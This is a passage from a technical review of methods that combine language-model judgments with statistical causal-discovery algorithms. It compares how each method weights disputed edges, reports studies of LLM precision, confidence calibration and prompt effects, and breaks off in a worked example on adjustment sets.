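CauTion assumes that the model is as reliable on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. When the researchers removed parts of the method and let the model decide every disputed pair, the graphs for Alarm and Win95pts were worse than with a simple majority vote among the algorithms. Peng and colleagues infer that their estimate of the model's reliability on disputed pairs is too high. The full method still beat both simpler rules, so the weights helped even though the assumption behind them was doubtful.

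The estimate is probably too high for existence. Algorithms easily agree that there is no edge between unrelated variables such as smoking and pollen, and those pairs are easy for a language model too. The disputed pairs probably include many like smoking and cough, where one variable affects the other only indirectly, and models often mistake these for direct causes. The bias may be smaller for direction, because a model that isn't given the data is less likely to have trouble with the same edges as the algorithms. Some bias may remain, because the agreed arrows may be the strongest and best-known effects.

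Some of the agreed pairs are also wrong. Multiplying the number of agreed pairs by their error rate gives a rough count of the mistakes CauTion accepted before querying the model.

| Network | Agreed pairs | Accuracy on agreed pairs | Errors in agreed pairs | CauTion's total errors | Disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 325 | 97.8% | 7 | 13 | 26 |
| Water | 465 | 92.7% | 34 | 39 | 31 |
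| Alarm | 643 | 99.8% | 1 | 5 | 23 |
| Barley | 1,058 | 98.2% | 19 | 43 | 70 |
| Win95pts | 2,754 | 99.6% | 11 | 28 | 96 |

On Water, nearly all the errors came from agreed pairs. CauTion found only 44 percent of the true arrows, but 91 percent of the arrows it drew were right, so most of its errors must have been arrows that all three algorithms had missed. Even a perfect model could not have restored them, because the program asks the model about agreed pairs only to test it. An accuracy of 92.7 percent is also less impressive than it looks, because answering "no edge" for every pair in Water would be right 87 percent of the time.

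The three algorithms agree partly because they analyse the same data and make similar assumptions. If a hidden variable causes both X and Y, all three may draw the same false edge between them. CauTion would then keep the edge and might also use it to test the model, in which case it would trust the model less for correctly rejecting the edge. Tests on the six networks could not reveal this problem because their simulated data included every variable.

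### Weights fixed in advance

LLM-CR, the conflict-resolution method of Batool and colleagues, is designed to get better answers from the model and then give them a fixed weight in the decision. It doesn't estimate reliability for each new graph.

GPT-4o first reads the names and descriptions of the variables and writes a schema, a set of rules for the whole graph. The schema classifies variables as likely root causes, intermediate variables or outcomes, specifies which kinds can affect which others (age may affect a blood test, but not the reverse), and lists forbidden arrows. GPT-4o then judges every possible arrow ten times, each time labelling it plausible, implausible or uncertain and explaining why. At least seven of the ten labels must agree. In a final check, GPT-4o keeps an arrow only if it can name a mechanism for that pair of variables.

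Meanwhile, GES builds a graph from the data. LLM-CR keeps the arrows that appear in both graphs and gives each disputed arrow a score with three parts:

score = 0.40 × BIC gain + 0.25 × HSIC gain + 0.35 × model's support

The BIC gain is how much the arrow improves the BIC. HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, can detect nonlinear dependence, and its gain measures how much of the unexplained variation in the effect the arrow accounts for. The program standardises all three parts of the score to put them on the same scale. It then adds each arrow that has a positive score and doesn't complete a loop. If the two graphs disagree about an arrow's direction, the program uses the direction with the higher score.

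The model's support also depends on semantic entropy, which measures how much the ten explanations differ in meaning. In its simplest form, it is −Σ p log p, where p is the share of explanations with a given meaning. Ten explanations that describe the same mechanism have an entropy of 0, while an even split between two mechanisms gives log 2, or about 0.69. LLM-CR gives the model less weight when the entropy is high. This avoids asking the model to rate its own confidence, but low entropy shows only that the explanations agree, and all ten can contain the same mistake. The researchers also set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to 0.1. At such a low temperature, the model may repeat an explanation even when its uncertainty is high.

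The researchers chose the three weights using the Sachs data, then tested the method on five other graphs. The table shows F1.

| Graph (variables) | GES | GPT-4o with descriptions | LLM-CR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coma (5) | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Agro (6) | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Gait (8) | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| Alzheimer (9) | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Cerebral palsy (11) | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

LLM-CR did much better than either source alone on four of the graphs, but GES alone did better on Gait. GPT-4o's answers were poor on that graph, yet LLM-CR gave them the same 35 percent weight as on the others. A method that estimated the model's reliability might have avoided the loss. A newer model might have too, since DeepSeek-v4-flash did far better than GPT-4o on what appears to be the same graph.

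Better questions seem to have contributed more than semantic entropy, the measure of uncertainty. On the Alzheimer graph, F1 fell from 0.88 to 0.57 without the schema, to 0.65 without the variable descriptions, and to 0.74 without semantic entropy. On the cerebral palsy graph, ignoring semantic entropy lowered F1 by only 0.02.

The scoring rule standardises scores, which normally makes their average zero, so an arrow has to score above the average disputed arrow instead of meeting a fixed standard. Even if every disputed arrow were false, some would probably score above zero. Standardising also keeps the model's share at 35 percent whether the study has a hundred patients or a million, whereas under Bayes' theorem the data should eventually outweigh any fixed opinion.

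LLM-CR also computes the gains with only the agreed arrows in place. In the smoking example, if bronchitis → cough is also disputed, smoking → cough will seem to improve the fit, because the graph doesn't yet explain why smokers cough.

### Averaging two sets of probabilities

*LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (Kitson and Constantinou, 2026) uses a simpler rule that gives the language models and the data equal weight. Each source supplies four probabilities for every pair of variables, which sum to 1: an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, an undirected edge and no edge. The data's probabilities are the frequencies of each result when three algorithms (PC, Tabu and FGES, a fast version of GES) run on many samples. The language models' probabilities come from 18 answers: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini each answer two versions of the prompt three times.

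Suppose every algorithm finds an edge between smoking and bronchitis. PC and FGES leave it undirected, while Tabu, which must direct every edge, always returns bronchitis → smoking. The language models assign a probability of 0.9 to smoking → bronchitis.

| Source | smoking → bronchitis | bronchitis → smoking | Undirected | No edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Models | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
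| Average | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

The program compares only the two directed options, so it draws smoking → bronchitis. Unlike CauTion, it doesn't treat one algorithm's arbitrary choice as a unanimous vote.

To build the final graph, the program keeps edges whose total probability of existing is at least 0.3, starting with the most probable and skipping any that would complete a loop. This low threshold lets either source add an edge alone. If no algorithm finds smoking → cough but the language models give it 0.7, the average is 0.35 and the graph includes the false edge. But the low threshold also keeps many true edges that only one source found. Across 26 published networks, the algorithms found 445 true edges in the data that the language models missed, and 379 of them remained after averaging.

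The averaged graph had a higher F1 than either source alone on 22 of the 26 networks. Its mean gain over the better source for each network was 0.056. However, some of the improvement over an ordinary algorithm came from averaging the algorithms, which doesn't require a language model.

| Graph | Mean F1 on 26 networks |
|---|---|
| Language models alone | 0.57 |
| A single algorithm, on average | 0.60 |
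| The three algorithms averaged | 0.66 |
| The better source for each network | 0.70 |
| Data and models averaged equally | 0.76 |
| Best weighting for each network, chosen with the reference graph | 0.79 |

The final graph's F1 was 0.161 higher than a single algorithm's. Averaging the algorithms accounts for 0.062 of that gain, and adding the models accounts for the other 0.099. The 0.056 is a stricter measure, because nobody could know in advance which source would be better for a given network.

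The data identified 80 percent of the true edges, compared with 60 percent for the models, but the models were more accurate about direction. They got the direction right for 96 percent of the edges they found, compared with 77 percent for the data. The 96 percent may overstate the models' accuracy because it excludes the edges they missed, which may be the less familiar ones. Hints about direction could also have leaked into the prompts, because Claude Opus 4.6 had seen each reference network when it wrote the variable descriptions.

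Most of the benefit came from better arrow directions. Adding the models corrected 210 of the 312 true arrows for which the data favoured the wrong direction or didn't clearly favour either. When the researchers converted the graphs to CPDAGs, which leave out directions that observational data can't determine, the advantage almost disappeared, with a mean SHD of 26.2 for the combined graph and 26.6 for the data alone.

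On one dataset, Sachs, combining the model with the data raised F1 from 0.61 to 0.73. But the graph learned from the data alone was within one error of the correct CPDAG, while the combined graph was 17 errors away. Averaging treats each pair of variables separately, so it can create colliders that the data rule out. Long and colleagues' method can't do this, because it is restricted to graphs in the equivalence class.

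The last row of the table shows the most that better weights for each network could have gained. The best weight for the data, chosen using the reference graph, ranged from 0.20 to 1.00 across networks, but using the best weight for each would have added only 0.027 to the mean F1. Kitson and Constantinou tried to choose the weights without the reference graph, using the BIC score or the variation among edges, and did not succeed. They apply the same weights to whether an edge exists and which way it points. Because the data were better at one of these questions and the models at the other, separate weights for the two questions, as in CauTion, might help more than separate weights for each network.

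### Letting the model judge the algorithms

*Causal Ensemble Agent* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a more limited role, rating the algorithms that detect edges instead of judging the edges directly. Six algorithms run on repeated samples of the data, and each one's support for an edge is the share of its runs that find the edge. The program averages the six shares and accepts the edge if the average is high enough. When the average is close to the threshold, GPT-5.5 rates each algorithm from 0 to 10 for that edge, and the program uses the ratings as weights in the average.

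Suppose one algorithm supports an edge in 90 percent of its runs and another in 20 percent. Equal weights give a combined support of 55 percent. If GPT-5.5 rates the algorithms 8 and 2, the combined support rises to 76 percent, and with the ratings reversed it falls to 34 percent. The result always lies between the lowest and highest support from any algorithm, so the model can't add an edge that no algorithm found. This protects against invented edges, but it also means the method misses any real edge that every algorithm missed.

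The program decides the skeleton first, then the colliders, then the remaining directions. Across eight datasets, replacing GPT-5.5's ratings with equal weights lowered the area under the precision-recall curve by about 12 percent on average. Having GPT-5.5 draw the graph itself lowered it by about 15 percent. The method beat each of its six algorithms on all five simulated networks, but results on the three real datasets were less clear. It tied with BOSS, one of the six, on Alzheimer data and did worse than BOSS on Sangiovese, a dataset about grapevines.

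Li and colleagues argue that this role keeps the final graph grounded in the data. But the prompt includes the variables' descriptions and each algorithm's result for the edge, along with an instruction to consider whether the edge is plausible. GPT-5.5 could therefore simply give high ratings to the algorithms whose results match its own assessment of the edge. There is some evidence that its ratings also reflect the quality of the algorithms. On Insurance, it gave its highest average rating to GES, one of the most accurate algorithms there, and its lowest to LiNGAM, the least accurate.

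If the algorithms leave an edge undirected, as they may for smoking and bronchitis, the program uses GPT-5.5 to choose the direction as a last resort.

### Finding a consistent set of claims

The methods above settle disputes one edge at a time. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (Li and Russo, 2026) instead looks for a set of claims that can all be true together. It builds on Causal ABA (assumption-based argumentation), a formal logic that treats test results and proposed arrows as claims that other claims can defeat. Its rules forbid loops and specify which independences a graph implies. Two claims attack each other if they can't both hold in one graph.

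In one example, education and race both affect occupation, and education and occupation both affect income. In a simulated dataset, independence tests correctly find that education and race are independent, but also wrongly find them independent given occupation. Because occupation is a collider, conditioning on it should make them dependent. A version of PC accepts both results and returns a partly wrong graph. Causal ABA finds that both results could hold only if education or race had no link to the other variables, which many other tests contradict. It drops the least credible results until the rest are consistent, and recovers the true graph.

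The language model adds required and forbidden arrows to this system. The program gives it only the variables' names and descriptions, and queries it five times. An arrow is kept only if it appears in all five answers, and a required arrow must also match a link that the data support. The model can therefore set the direction of a link but not create one, and strong statistical evidence can override its answers. Repeating the query removes unstable answers but not mistakes the model makes every time.

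Unlike weighted scores, the logic lets users see why an arrow was rejected. If the model requires cough → bronchitis, the system can show which test results conflict with that arrow. The wrong arrow bronchitis → smoking conflicts with no test result, so the system keeps it unless another claim from the model contradicts it. The logic also takes a lot of computation, because the program has to list every candidate path between variables.

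### Guarantees that hold for a bad expert

None of the methods above comes with a proof that bad advice can't do lasting harm. Li and colleagues prove that their method finds the right skeleton and colliders with unlimited data, but the proof assumes that the weighted support ends up above the threshold for everything true and below it for everything false, which bad ratings could prevent.

Guess2Graph, from Hiremath and colleagues, has a stronger guarantee because the expert's guess changes only the order in which the algorithm tests pairs of variables, never the outcome of a test. The algorithm starts with the pairs the expert believes are unlinked.

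With limited data, the order in which an algorithm tests links can change the result. Algorithms like PC delete a link as soon as one test finds independence, so every test of a true link is another chance to delete it by mistake. A variable with three other neighbours has eight possible sets to hold fixed, counting the empty one. If each test had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly finding independence, the algorithm would delete a true link 34 percent of the time. With one other neighbour there are only two sets, and the risk falls to about 10 percent. Deleting false links early leaves fewer neighbours, so the algorithm is less likely to delete the true links it tests later.

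As the sample grows, the tests become reliable and the order stops mattering. The algorithm then finds the right skeleton even if all the expert's guesses were wrong. The proof doesn't depend on the expert's accuracy, but it relies on PC's usual assumptions, such as no hidden common causes.

For small samples, Hiremath and colleagues prove a weaker result about gPC-Guess, their redesigned version of PC. If the expert is right about each pair at least half the time, following its guesses is at least as likely, on average, to produce a perfect skeleton as testing in random order, and the odds improve with the expert's accuracy. This proof does assume that the expert's errors are independent and equally likely for every pair, much as Long and colleagues' method does. It also compares gPC-Guess only with the same algorithm in random order, not with ordinary PC, which tests small sets of neighbours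 first because those tests are more reliable. gPC-Guess loses that advantage in order to use the expert's guesses sooner. In simulations, it had the best F1 only when the expert was right at least 70 percent of the time.

With guesses from Claude Opus 4.1 and 100 samples of the Sachs data, gPC-Guess scored about 10 percentage points higher on skeleton F1 than the other algorithms. It also did better than Claude alone. When simulated experts did worse than chance, F1 fell by about 8 percent.

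These proofs cover only the skeleton, whereas Kitson and Constantinou found that models are most useful for directing edges. No similar guarantee is possible for directing an edge like the one between smoking and bronchitis, because observational data alone can't correct an expert who gets the direction wrong, so a method that has to be safe with any expert must leave that edge undirected.

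## Which edges do language models get wrong, and how sure are they?

Hiremath and colleagues' guarantee for small samples requires an expert who is right about each pair at least half the time, and a soft prior requires stated probabilities that are close to the truth. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) tested both the accuracy of language models and the reliability of their stated confidence. They asked 12 open models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, whether A causes B for every ordered pair of variables in six published graphs. Five prompt styles brought the total to about 2.5 million questions. The models saw no data and answered yes or no with a confidence between 0 and 100 percent.

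### Too many arrows

On most graphs, the models found about half or more of the true edges, but they added many more false ones. Averaged over prompts, recall was higher than precision in 68 of the 72 combinations of model and graph. The table gives averages for the five larger models, which have 31 to 72 billion parameters. The last two columns compare their structural Hamming distance (SHD) with that of a graph with no edges.

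| Graph (variables) | Precision | Recall | F1 | SHD, larger models | SHD, empty graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsiaM (7) | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 6 | 8 |
| River Status (15) | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 61 | 25 |
| COVID (20) | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 40 | 26 |
| Coal Gasifier (39) | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 333 | 39 |
| Hepar2 (70) | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 923 | 123 |
| Munin1 (186) | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 9,300 | 273 |

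On every graph except AsiaM, the empty graph was closer to the reference. The smaller models had a lower F1 than the larger ones on five graphs and the same F1 on Munin1, a graph about the electrical testing of muscles. Size helped most on AsiaM, a small graph about lung disease that some of the larger models may have known from training.

Older models also proposed too many edges. *CausalBN-Bench* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models from the GPT-4 era and earlier on 15 networks. The models' graphs were much denser than those from discovery algorithms and included most of the correct edges, but also many wrong ones. On networks with more than 50 variables, even the best models often scored less than half as well as conventional algorithms.

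### Why false positives cost so much in a sparse graph

A graph with 20 variables has 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs. Suppose 25 of them have an arrow, and a model finds 60 percent of these but also draws arrows for 28 percent of the other pairs. It draws 15 correct arrows and 99 false ones, so its precision is 15/114, or 13 percent. To reach 50 percent precision with the same recall, it would have to draw arrows for only about 4 percent of the pairs that have none.

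The problem gets worse as graphs grow, because the number of pairs rises with the square of the number of variables, while the number of true arrows usually rises much more slowly. In the next table, only the graph changes, and the model's two rates stay fixed. The first row is the smoking example, and the last has the dimensions of Munin1.

| Variables | Ordered pairs | True arrows | Correct arrows drawn | False arrows drawn | Precision | F1 |
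|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 35% | 0.44 |
| 20 | 380 | 25 | 15 | 99 | 13% | 0.22 |
| 186 | 34,410 | 273 | 164 | 9,558 | 1.7% | 0.03 |

The F1 in the last row matches the models' scores on Munin1. So a lower F1 on larger graphs doesn't necessarily mean that the models are worse at those graphs' subjects. Kumar and colleagues suspect that technical variable names also lower scores, because every model scored higher on River Status than any model did on Coal Gasifier. But the same fixed rates would give an F1 of 0.33 on River Status and 0.10 on Coal Gasifier, close to the larger models' averages of 0.30 and 0.10. The COVID graph, about the risks and benefits of a vaccine, is an exception. The larger models scored nearly twice what the fixed rates predict, perhaps because the graph's concepts are so familiar.

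The same model looks far more useful if a discovery algorithm first narrows down the pairs. Suppose the algorithm finds 30 links, 22 of them real, and the program asks the model only about those 30, giving the correct direction for the real ones. With the same two rates, the model would confirm about 13 real links and 2 false ones, a precision of about 85 percent. It would also reject about 9 real links, so deleting every link the model rejects would be a mistake.

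### Direct, indirect and reversed causes

Kumar and colleagues divided the pairs with no arrow from A to B into three groups: those where the true arrow runs from B to A, those where A affects B only through other variables, and all others.

| True relation | Example from the smoking graph | Wrong yeses | Wrong yeses with stated confidence of 80% or more | Share of all false arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
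| Reversed | bronchitis → smoking | 36.0% | 84.6% | 1.5% |
| Indirect | smoking → cough | 40.0% | 80.8% | 9% |
| Other | pollen → smoking | 28.2% | 78.4% | 89% |

The models had the highest error rate on pairs that are causally related. They seem to detect that two variables are related without reliably identifying how. Still, reversed and indirect pairs account for only about a tenth of the false arrows, because a sparse graph has many more pairs of other kinds.

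The percentages mostly describe Munin1, which supplied 83 percent of the questions, but the ranking holds more widely. Indirect pairs had a higher error rate than the "other" group on all six graphs, and reversed pairs had a higher rate than that group on five.

Part of the trouble with indirect causes comes from the wording of the prompts. The main prompts open with the question of whether A causes B, and the word "directly" appears only in the request for a confidence score. Smoking causes coughing, so "yes" is a reasonable answer. The prompt template also has no place to list the other variables, so it doesn't show whether the graph includes bronchitis as a step between the two.

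Asking only for direct causal relationships does not stop language models from drawing edges between variables that are linked only indirectly or by a common cause. Kitson and Constantinou asked for direct relationships in a single prompt that listed all the variables. Of the models' false edges, 31 percent were indirect effects, and another 30 percent joined variables with a common cause, like height and reading skill. Only 7 percent were true edges pointing the wrong way, compared with 60 percent of the discovery algorithms' false edges.

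Some researchers now design methods that assume an expert will confuse direct and indirect causes. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) simulates an expert who is asked whether A causes B, where the correct answer is yes whenever a chain of arrows leads from A to B. This expert cannot rule out a false shortcut like smoking → cough. When the simulated expert knew which edges were direct, precision improved and recall stayed the same.

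### How the prompt changes the answers

The five prompt styles gave the model the variable names alone, names with definitions, definitions with a request to reason step by step, five solved examples, or examples and reasoning together. The table averages the results for two of the larger models over the six graphs. The last column instead covers all 12 models and gives the share of indirect pairs for which they wrongly answered yes with at least 80 percent confidence.

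| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B, precision / recall | Gemma 4 31B, precision / recall | Confident errors on indirect pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 0.29 / 0.18 | 0.24 / 0.52 | 13.6% |
| Definitions | 0.30 / 0.16 | 0.24 / 0.84 | 21.7% |
| Reasoning | 0.20 / 0.84 | 0.24 / 0.82 | 35.2% |
| Examples | 0.21 / 0.65 | 0.28 / 0.74 | 35.8% |
| Examples and reasoning | 0.17 / 0.84 | 0.23 / 0.84 | 55.2% |

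Asking Llama to reason raised its recall from 0.16 to 0.84 but lowered its precision by a third. A model that has to explain its answer can probably generate some route from almost any variable to almost any other. The request affected Gemma much less. No prompt style was best for every model and graph.

The solved examples may have encouraged false arrows. The answer is yes in three of the five, whereas in Munin1 only about one ordered pair in 126 has an arrow. The two with the answer no are about exercise and income, and height and intelligence. Neither shows the model that it should also answer no when the cause is indirect or the direction is wrong. All five examples give a confidence between 88 and 98 percent, which the models may have copied.

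Descriptions of the variables can matter as much as the choice of model. In tests by Batool and colleagues, descriptions raised GPT-4o's F1 from 0.07 to 0.72 on Agro, a graph about filtering milk. They raised Qwen3-8B's F1 from 0.11 to 0.73 on the Alzheimer graph but lowered it from 0.44 to 0.37 on Gait. The larger Qwen3-14B reached only 0.09 on the Alzheimer graph with the same descriptions.

Some prompts are designed to produce extra edges. *CausalSteward* (2026), a system of language-model agents for causal discovery, uses a prompt that includes the words "an edge more is better than an edge less". This approach makes sense only if a later step removes the surplus edges.

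Even switching a causal question from the active to the passive voice can change a model's answer. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025) compared models' answers to both versions and found them much less consistent when the proposed relation was backwards and should have been rejected. Models built for reasoning had the same weakness.

### Four measures of confidence

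If a model were less confident when it was wrong, a program could discount its mistakes. Kumar and colleagues compared four measures of confidence:

- **Stated confidence** is the percentage that the model writes next to its answer.
- **Token probability** comes from the scores that the model assigns to possible next words. If yes has the score z₁ and no has z₂, the probability of yes is exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂)).
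- **Agreement across prompts** is the share of the five prompts that produced the majority answer.
- **Agreement across models** is the share of models in the same size group that gave the majority answer to the same prompt.

They judged each measure in two ways. The first is calibration, which means that answers with 80 percent confidence should be right 80 percent of the time. To measure it, they sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and calculated

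calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × (accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin)²

If every answer has a confidence of 0.9 but only 60 percent are right, the error is 0.3², or 0.09. Many papers get larger numbers because they use the absolute gap instead of its square. The square root of Kumar and colleagues' figures gives a typical gap in percentage points.

The second is AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence that is unrelated to correctness scores 0.5. A model can be well calibrated and still do poorly on AUROC. For example, a model that is right 80 percent of the time and always reports 80 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

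| Measure | Calibration error, larger models | Typical gap | AUROC, larger models | AUROC, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across prompts | 0.016 | 13 points | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Agreement across models | 0.024 | 15 points | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence | 0.205 | 45 points | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Token probability | 0.217 | 47 points | 0.58 | 0.61 |

A mismatch between the prompts and the scoring probably explains much of why the AUROC is below 0.5, which would otherwise mean that the models were more confident when they were wrong. Several prompts ask for the model's confidence "that A directly causes B". A model that is sure there is no such effect can sensibly answer "No, 0%", but the scoring treats this as a no with zero confidence.

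Llama 3.3 70B seems to have done this on Coal Gasifier. Given only names, it found none of the true arrows and had a calibration error of 0.94. An error that large is possible only if the model almost always answered no, was nearly always right, and gave confidences close to zero. When the prompt included solved examples, such as "No, 90%", the error fell to 0.01. The table therefore probably understates how informative stated confidence can be.

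The token probabilities have a similar problem. When Qwen2.5 72B reasoned step by step about Munin1, its token probabilities implied a near-certain yes for every pair of variables, yet it wrote yes for fewer than a third of them. The researchers may have measured the probabilities before the model had reached an answer. Token probabilities sometimes worked well with simpler prompts. Llama 3.1 70B had an AUROC of 0.87 and a calibration error of 0.001 when given only the names of the COVID variables.

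The confusion over whether the percentage means confidence in the answer or in the arrow doesn't affect the false positives, because the two are the same when a model answers yes. The models did give at least 80 percent confidence to more than four-fifths of their false arrows on reversed and indirect pairs.

A method that uses the model's stated confidence as a soft prior would give it far too much weight. In the 20-variable example, 6.6 percent of ordered pairs have an arrow. A yes from the model raises the probability of an arrow to only 13 percent, and a no lowers it to 3.8 percent. A stated confidence of 80 percent adds its log-odds, 1.4, to the graph's log score, but the correct probability of 13 percent would subtract 1.9.

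Agreement did better on average, but Kumar and colleagues report that its advantage was not statistically significant. Their test could not have found a significant difference with only six graphs, because the smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁶, or 0.031, and correcting for six comparisons raises it to 0.19. In 23 of the 24 comparisons between a form of agreement and one of the other two measures, agreement did better on every graph. This is fairly good evidence that agreement works better for these graphs and prompts, although the two measurement problems probably exaggerate the difference.

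### What a threshold on agreement gains and loses

With five prompts, a threshold of 0.8 keeps an arrow only if it appears in the answers to at least four prompts. For the larger models, this removed 45 percent of the arrows and raised average precision from 0.25 to 0.33. F1 barely changed, falling from 0.314 to 0.310, because the threshold also removed correct arrows.

If the threshold changed the results by the same proportions in the 20-variable example, about 63 of the 114 arrows would remain, 11 of them right and 52 wrong. It would remove 47 false arrows and 4 correct ones. This would be worthwhile if the answers were to become hard constraints, since a wrong constraint can cause other errors. It would be less useful if the program used the model's answers only to suggest edges that the data can then test.

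On average, an arrow that at least four of the five prompts supported was correct only a third of the time, so the level of agreement isn't the probability that an arrow is correct. Agreement looked well calibrated overall because most pairs of variables have no arrow between them, and the prompts were usually right when they agreed that there was none.

Agreement across models was the best way to rank candidate arrows. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds, was 0.27 for the larger models, compared with about 0.07 for a random ranking.

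### Why a three-way question did not help

A model asked separately about A → B and B → A can answer yes to both, so Kumar and colleagues tried a single question with three options: A directly causes B, B directly causes A, or no direct edge. They tested it with four models on four graphs, giving the models definitions of both variables.

F1 rose for three of the models and fell for the fourth. Only Gemma 4 31B improved both its F1 and its structural Hamming distance (SHD), and its F1 rose only from 0.270 to 0.275. Llama 3.3 70B went from finding 8 percent of the true arrows to 80 percent, but it added so many false ones that its normalised SHD worsened from 0.07 to 0.29.

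| Model | Pairs without an edge that got an arrow | Recall when the true answer was "A causes B" | Recall when the true answer was "B causes A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 13% | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 4B | 63% | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 0.99 | 0.00 |

Llama and Qwen apparently answered "A causes B" for most pairs, regardless of the variables. Each pair appeared in only one order, so a preference for the first option could be mistaken for causal knowledge whenever the cause came first. Asking about each pair in both orders and averaging the answers, as Darvariu and colleagues did, would at least have cancelled out this preference.

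The three-way question also uses the words "directly causes" in every relevant option. False arrows remained common, so the original question's vague wording cannot be the only reason for them.

### Wrong on 36 percent, or right on 96 percent?

Kumar and colleagues found that models accepted 36 percent of reversed arrows, while Kitson and Constantinou reported that models gave the correct direction for 96 percent of the true edges they detected. These figures do not contradict each other, because the first is a share of reversed arrows and the second is a share of detected true edges.

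Suppose a model is asked separately about each direction of 100 true arrows. It answers yes to both directions for 34 arrows, yes only to the correct direction for 31, yes only to the wrong direction for 2, and no to both for 33. It has therefore accepted 36 of the 100 reversed arrows. Suppose also that when the model accepts both directions, a program chooses the one with the higher probability, and that this choice is right for 33 of the 34 arrows. Of the 67 edges detected, 64, or 96 percent, then have the correct direction.

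The studies also used different models and prompts. Kitson and Constantinou tested three commercial models, which each proposed a whole graph at once and listed only edges with a probability of at least 0.5. Their largest network had 70 variables, whereas more than half of the reversed arrows in Kumar and colleagues' study came from Munin1, a network with 186 variables.

The three-way question gives a fairer comparison, because it also measures direction only among the true edges that a model detects. Across the four models and four graphs, models got the direction wrong for between 0 and 30 percent of these edges, with an average of about 10 percent. That average is too low because in River Status the cause always came first in the prompt, so a model could get every direction right by always choosing the first option. Without that graph, the average is about 14 percent.

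If an algorithm has already found a real link and the model only has to give its direction, the accuracy among detected edges is the more relevant figure. If the model is allowed to propose its own arrows, the 36 percent matters more, because each of those answers could put a backward arrow in the graph.

### What about the newest models?

Kumar and colleagues tested 12 models, all open and fairly small by current standards. No one appears to have published a similar test of the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models may still draw too many arrows. In the cerebral palsy experiments, DeepSeek-v4-flash's F1 of 0.71 on the gait graph implies that it drew about 11 false arrows alongside the 15 correct ones.

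The closest test of a frontier model is *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which asked 13 models to find the direct causes of an outcome in simulated experiments. The variable names were random strings, so they carried no meaning, and the models could collect only a limited amount of data. To tell a direct cause from an indirect one, a model had to change one variable while holding the others fixed.

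When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 results from such controlled experiments, it found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases. It did so in only 9 when the other variables were free to change, so that the results mixed direct and indirect effects. When it planned its own experiments, it rarely held the other variables fixed. GPT-6 Astra held them fixed without being told to and found exactly the right causes every time. Two other models also ran controlled experiments without being told to, and they found exactly the right causes in 60 and 53 percent of cases.

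Performance on such tasks can fall quickly as graphs grow. In *CausaLab* (2026), another test in which models learn a graph by experimenting, GPT-5.2 outperformed the smaller GPT-5-mini, but both did worse once the graph had six or seven variables.

GPT-6 Astra's result shows that a current model can distinguish direct from indirect causes when it can run experiments. Nobody seems to have measured how often GPT-6 Astra would add an arrow for an indirect cause, such as smoking → cough, when it refines a graph from variable names alone and can't run experiments.

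## What does a wrong edge do to an estimated effect?

Researchers usually want a causal graph so they can estimate an effect, such as how much a treatment helps patients recover. They use the graph to choose which other variables to hold fixed when they compare patients. Only some wrong edges make that choice invalid, so the number of errors in a graph is a poor guide to how wrong the estimates will be.

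### Choosing what to adjust for

Suppose doctors give more treatment to sicker patients. Severity is then a confounder, a common cause of treatment and outcome, and heavily treated patients may recover slowly only because they were sicker to begin with. Researchers can remove this distortion by adjusting for severity. They compare equally ill patients who received different amounts of treatment, then average over all levels of severity. With X for treatment, Y for recovery and Z for severity,

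E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_z E[Y | x, z] · P(z)

Here do(X = x) means that someone sets the treatment to x for every patient, instead of observing who happens to get x. A valid adjustment set is a set of variables for which this kind of formula gives the right answer.

A mediator is a variable through which the treatment acts. If a drug speeds recovery by lowering blood pressure, adjusting for blood pressure removes part of the effect that the study is trying to measure. *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* (2026) says the treatment may then not get "credit" for the improvement. A confounder can also correlate with both treatment and recovery, but the study should adjust for it. The direction of the arrow between the variable and the treatment distinguishes a confounder from a mediator.

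Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, sort variables with the back-door criterion. An adjustment set meets this criterion if it contains nothing that the treatment affects and blocks every path between the treatment and the outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment. The set of all the treatment's direct causes always meets it, provided that the study recorded them all and the outcome isn't one of them. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) points out that an ordinary algorithm can find a valid set once the graph is available. This step therefore doesn't need a language model, but the algorithm assumes that the graph is correct.

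### How one reversed arrow hides a working treatment

Let severity Z have variance 1, and let

X = Z + noise

Y = X − 2Z + noise

where both noise terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The true graph has the arrows Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y, and one more unit of treatment raises recovery by 1. An analyst with this graph adjusts for severity and gets the right answer, 1.

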